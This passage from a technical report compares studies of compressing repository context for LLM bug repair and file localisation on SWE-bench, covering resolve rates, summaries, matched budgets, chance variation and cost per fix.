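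Methods that delete tokens did badly. On Python generation, their scores fell to the level reached without any repository code once the context was 7 to 12 times shorter. With a smaller model, the two methods based on perplexity scored worse on Python completion than using no repository code, even at about fourfold compression. Feng and colleagues blame the loss of Python's indentation, which these methods delete because it is easy to predict, even though it determines which lines belong together.

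None of these scores shows whether a patch would work, because an answer can closely resemble the real code and still fail its tests. Compressing code into vectors or pictures would also make it hard to quote a line exactly, since the reconstructed code contained errors even at fourfold compression.

### Can a summary find the file?

Finding a file is a task where exact text may matter much less. The `words.py` file from earlier could have this summary:

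> Text helpers. `first_word` returns the first word of a text and `count_words` counts its words.

That is enough to choose the file when an issue reports a crash in `first_word`, but it doesn't help with writing the patch, which has to quote the line `return text.split()[0]`.

Caumartin and colleagues tested this idea on Verified and on the bug localisation tasks in Long Code Arena. They represented each file in five ways: its path, its full source code, and three texts written by a language model. The first text was a short summary of the file's role and its main classes and functions, the second was a detailed technical description, and the third was a set of five invented bug reports that the file might receive.

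The short summaries gave the best balance of accuracy and cost. Compared with paths alone, they raised the share of tasks where a correct file ranked in the top five by up to 40%. The 40% is probably a relative increase, because the paper elsewhere describes a rise from 89.8% to 94.0% as 4.7%. The summaries were 10.4 to 20.9 times shorter than the source code. An average SWE-bench codebase has about 4.4 million tokens by the rough estimate given earlier, so its summaries would take up about 210,000 to 420,000 tokens. A model with a million-token window could read all the summaries at once, but not all the code.

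Full source code was more accurate than summaries in some settings, and the smaller language models had trouble matching a summary to an issue. Different representations also found different files. Merging the results from two of them put a correct file in the top five for 83.4% of Verified tasks.

The study did not test signatures alone (the function and class header lines that Agentless uses to outline a file). The short summaries name the main classes and functions but also describe the file's purpose, so their success does not show that signatures alone would be enough.

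A model has to read every file to write the summaries, which uses tokens. The summaries save tokens overall if many issues reuse them and the program rewrites only those whose files have changed. For a single bug, writing them could use more tokens than it saves.

A system can use summaries to choose files and then load those files in full. CQ2-CARE, the selector that Yang and colleagues built, does nearly this, but it chooses from file paths instead of summaries. None of these studies measured how many more bugs a model fixes when the system chooses files from summaries.

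### Why the repair studies disagree

The experiments differ in what the model received and which baseline the researchers used. The table includes Shi and Chen's test of Paritok-4B, the compressor that copies selected lines from the gold files. The last column shows the change in resolve rate from the baseline in the fourth column.

| Study | Fault location supplied? | Code to edit left intact? | Baseline | Could the model reread files? | Might it have memorised the fixes? | Change in points |
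|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues (SWEzze) | Yes, predicted | Yes | Uncompressed | No | Yes, Verified | +2.0 to +4.6 |
| Shi and Chen | Yes, gold files | No, lines removed | Uncompressed | No | Yes, Lite | −4.3 |
| Yang and colleagues (four compressors) | No | No, tokens or lines removed | Whole files of equal size | No | Less likely, issues from 2025 and 2026 | −17.7 to −2.0 |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Lines removed, originals available | Uncompressed | Yes | Yes, Verified | −0.6 to +1.4 |
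| Luk and colleagues | No | Text removed, originals available | Uncompressed | Yes | Yes, Lite and public Pro tasks | −2.0 |

Three compressors (LLMLingua-2, LongCodeZip and SWE-Pruner) appear in more than one study, which helps to separate these differences. In Jia and colleagues' test, LLMLingua-2 removed about two-thirds of the supporting code, and the number of fixes changed by −7 to +6 out of 500. In the equal-budget experiment, it removed only about a third of GPT-5.6's context, yet the resolve rate fell 16.3 points below the model's rate with the longer context. Both comparisons use an uncompressed baseline, so neither the baseline nor the amount of compression can explain the gap.

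The outcome most likely depends on whether LLMLingua-2 garbles code that the patch has to quote. If it garbles `count_words` but leaves `first_word` intact, a model can still write a valid patch for `first_word`, because the patch quotes nothing from the damaged function. In the equal-budget experiment, the compressor garbled the lines that the patch had to quote. Shi and Chen's result fits this explanation, since they also supplied the right files but compressed the code that needed editing.

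SWE-Pruner's results show the value of letting an agent go back to the full text after pruning. When models had one attempt and no tools, pruned context scored lower than whole files of equal size, by 2.0 points with GPT-5.6 and 7.3 points with Claude Opus 5. When an agent could request the full text, pruning reduced the number of solved tasks by at most three out of 500. The two tests used different baselines, which makes them harder to compare.

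A method that beats a long, cluttered context can still lose to a better selection of the same length. Jia and colleagues did not test the simplest alternative to SWEzze, which is to keep only the top of Agentless's ranked list, up to the same length. If that did as well, the benefit would come from having less code rather than from SWEzze's choice of code.

Memorised fixes can make compression look safer than it is. This is a concern for the SWEzze results, because GPT-5.2 had memorised details of at least one Verified fix. But memorisation cannot easily explain why SWEzze beat the full context, since the model had the same memorised information in both cases.

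### Checks that expose a misleading result

Running a model without the supporting code shows whether it needed that code. Qwen3-Coder-Next produced 193 of 200 fixes with no supporting code and 192 (96%) when SWE-Pruner made the code 50 times shorter, so this test can't show whether SWE-Pruner kept the useful context. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.6 solved only 8.7% of recent issues without any source code, so their test could detect the loss of useful context.

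The two runs removed different things. Jia and colleagues' version still supplied the fault location, so a model could score high either because the location was enough or because it remembered the fix. Removing the location as well would help distinguish these two explanations.

A gold-file run shows how much a better choice of files could help. Without one, a researcher may blame the compressor for bugs that the model cannot fix anyway, or for files that an earlier step never found. GPT-5.2 with SWEzze left 211 Verified tasks unsolved. Some of those failures may have started when Agentless chose the wrong location, which no compressor can correct, and supplying the gold files would show how many.

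**Matched budgets** prevent a method from winning because it kept more text. For GPT-5.2, the compression rates imply these average lengths for the supporting code:

| Compressor | Tokens kept | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| LLMLingua-2 | about 5,300 | 272 |
| SWEzze | about 2,400 | 289 |
| LongCodeZip | about 2,000 | 284 |
| SWE-Pruner | about 700 | 270 |

SWEzze clearly did better than LLMLingua-2, which kept twice as much context. Its five-task lead over LongCodeZip is harder to interpret, because SWEzze kept about 17% more tokens. With DeepSeek, SWEzze kept fewer tokens than LongCodeZip and led by 23 tasks, so extra length does not explain its advantage in general.

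Studies should count patches that the grader could not apply separately from patches that applied but did not fix the bug. In the equal-budget experiment, patches that could not be applied accounted for more than half of the issues that GPT-5.6 solved with whole files but not with LLMLingua-2. Jia and colleagues report only whether patches passed, so some of SWEzze's gain could come from patches that fit the files better. The ContextSniper results show that errors in the grading software should also be counted separately.

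**Repeated samples** show how large a difference chance can produce. Suppose that two runs with the same context disagree on *d* tasks, and that each disagreement is equally likely to favour either run. The gap between their totals will then usually be smaller than

$$2\sqrt{d}$$

When Yang and colleagues collected second patches, 8.7% to 18.9% of the outcomes changed. On 500 tasks, that would be about 44 to 95 changed outcomes, so chance could produce a gap of 13 to 19 tasks. SWEzze's gains of 22 and 23 tasks are slightly larger than that, but chance could explain its gain of 10 with Qwen. The overall result is more convincing because all three models improved. On 50 tasks, the same calculation gives a gap of four to six, so the one-task difference in the ContextSniper study is almost no evidence either way.

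**The total cost, including the compressor,** can rise even when the repair step uses fewer tokens. Jia and colleagues count only the tokens in the repair step, leaving out the work of finding the fault and running SWEzze. Token counts can also exaggerate savings in agents, because much of what an agent rereads is cheap cached text. ContextSniper used 40% fewer tokens on Pro but cost only 19% less, and it needs a second model to index the code.

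The fairest figure for a user is the cost per fixed bug, which is the cost per task divided by the resolve rate. Yang and colleagues' results with GPT-5.6 show why:

| Context | Cost per issue | Resolve rate | Cost per fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | $0.199 | 46.3% | $0.43 |
| Whole files chosen by CQ2-CARE | $0.151 | 43.7% | $0.35 |
| LLMLingua-2 | $0.168 to $0.177 | 30.0% | $0.56 to $0.59 |

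Compressing the context with LLMLingua-2 cut the cost of each attempt by 11% to 16% but raised the cost of each successful repair by at least 30%, even before counting the compressor's computing time.
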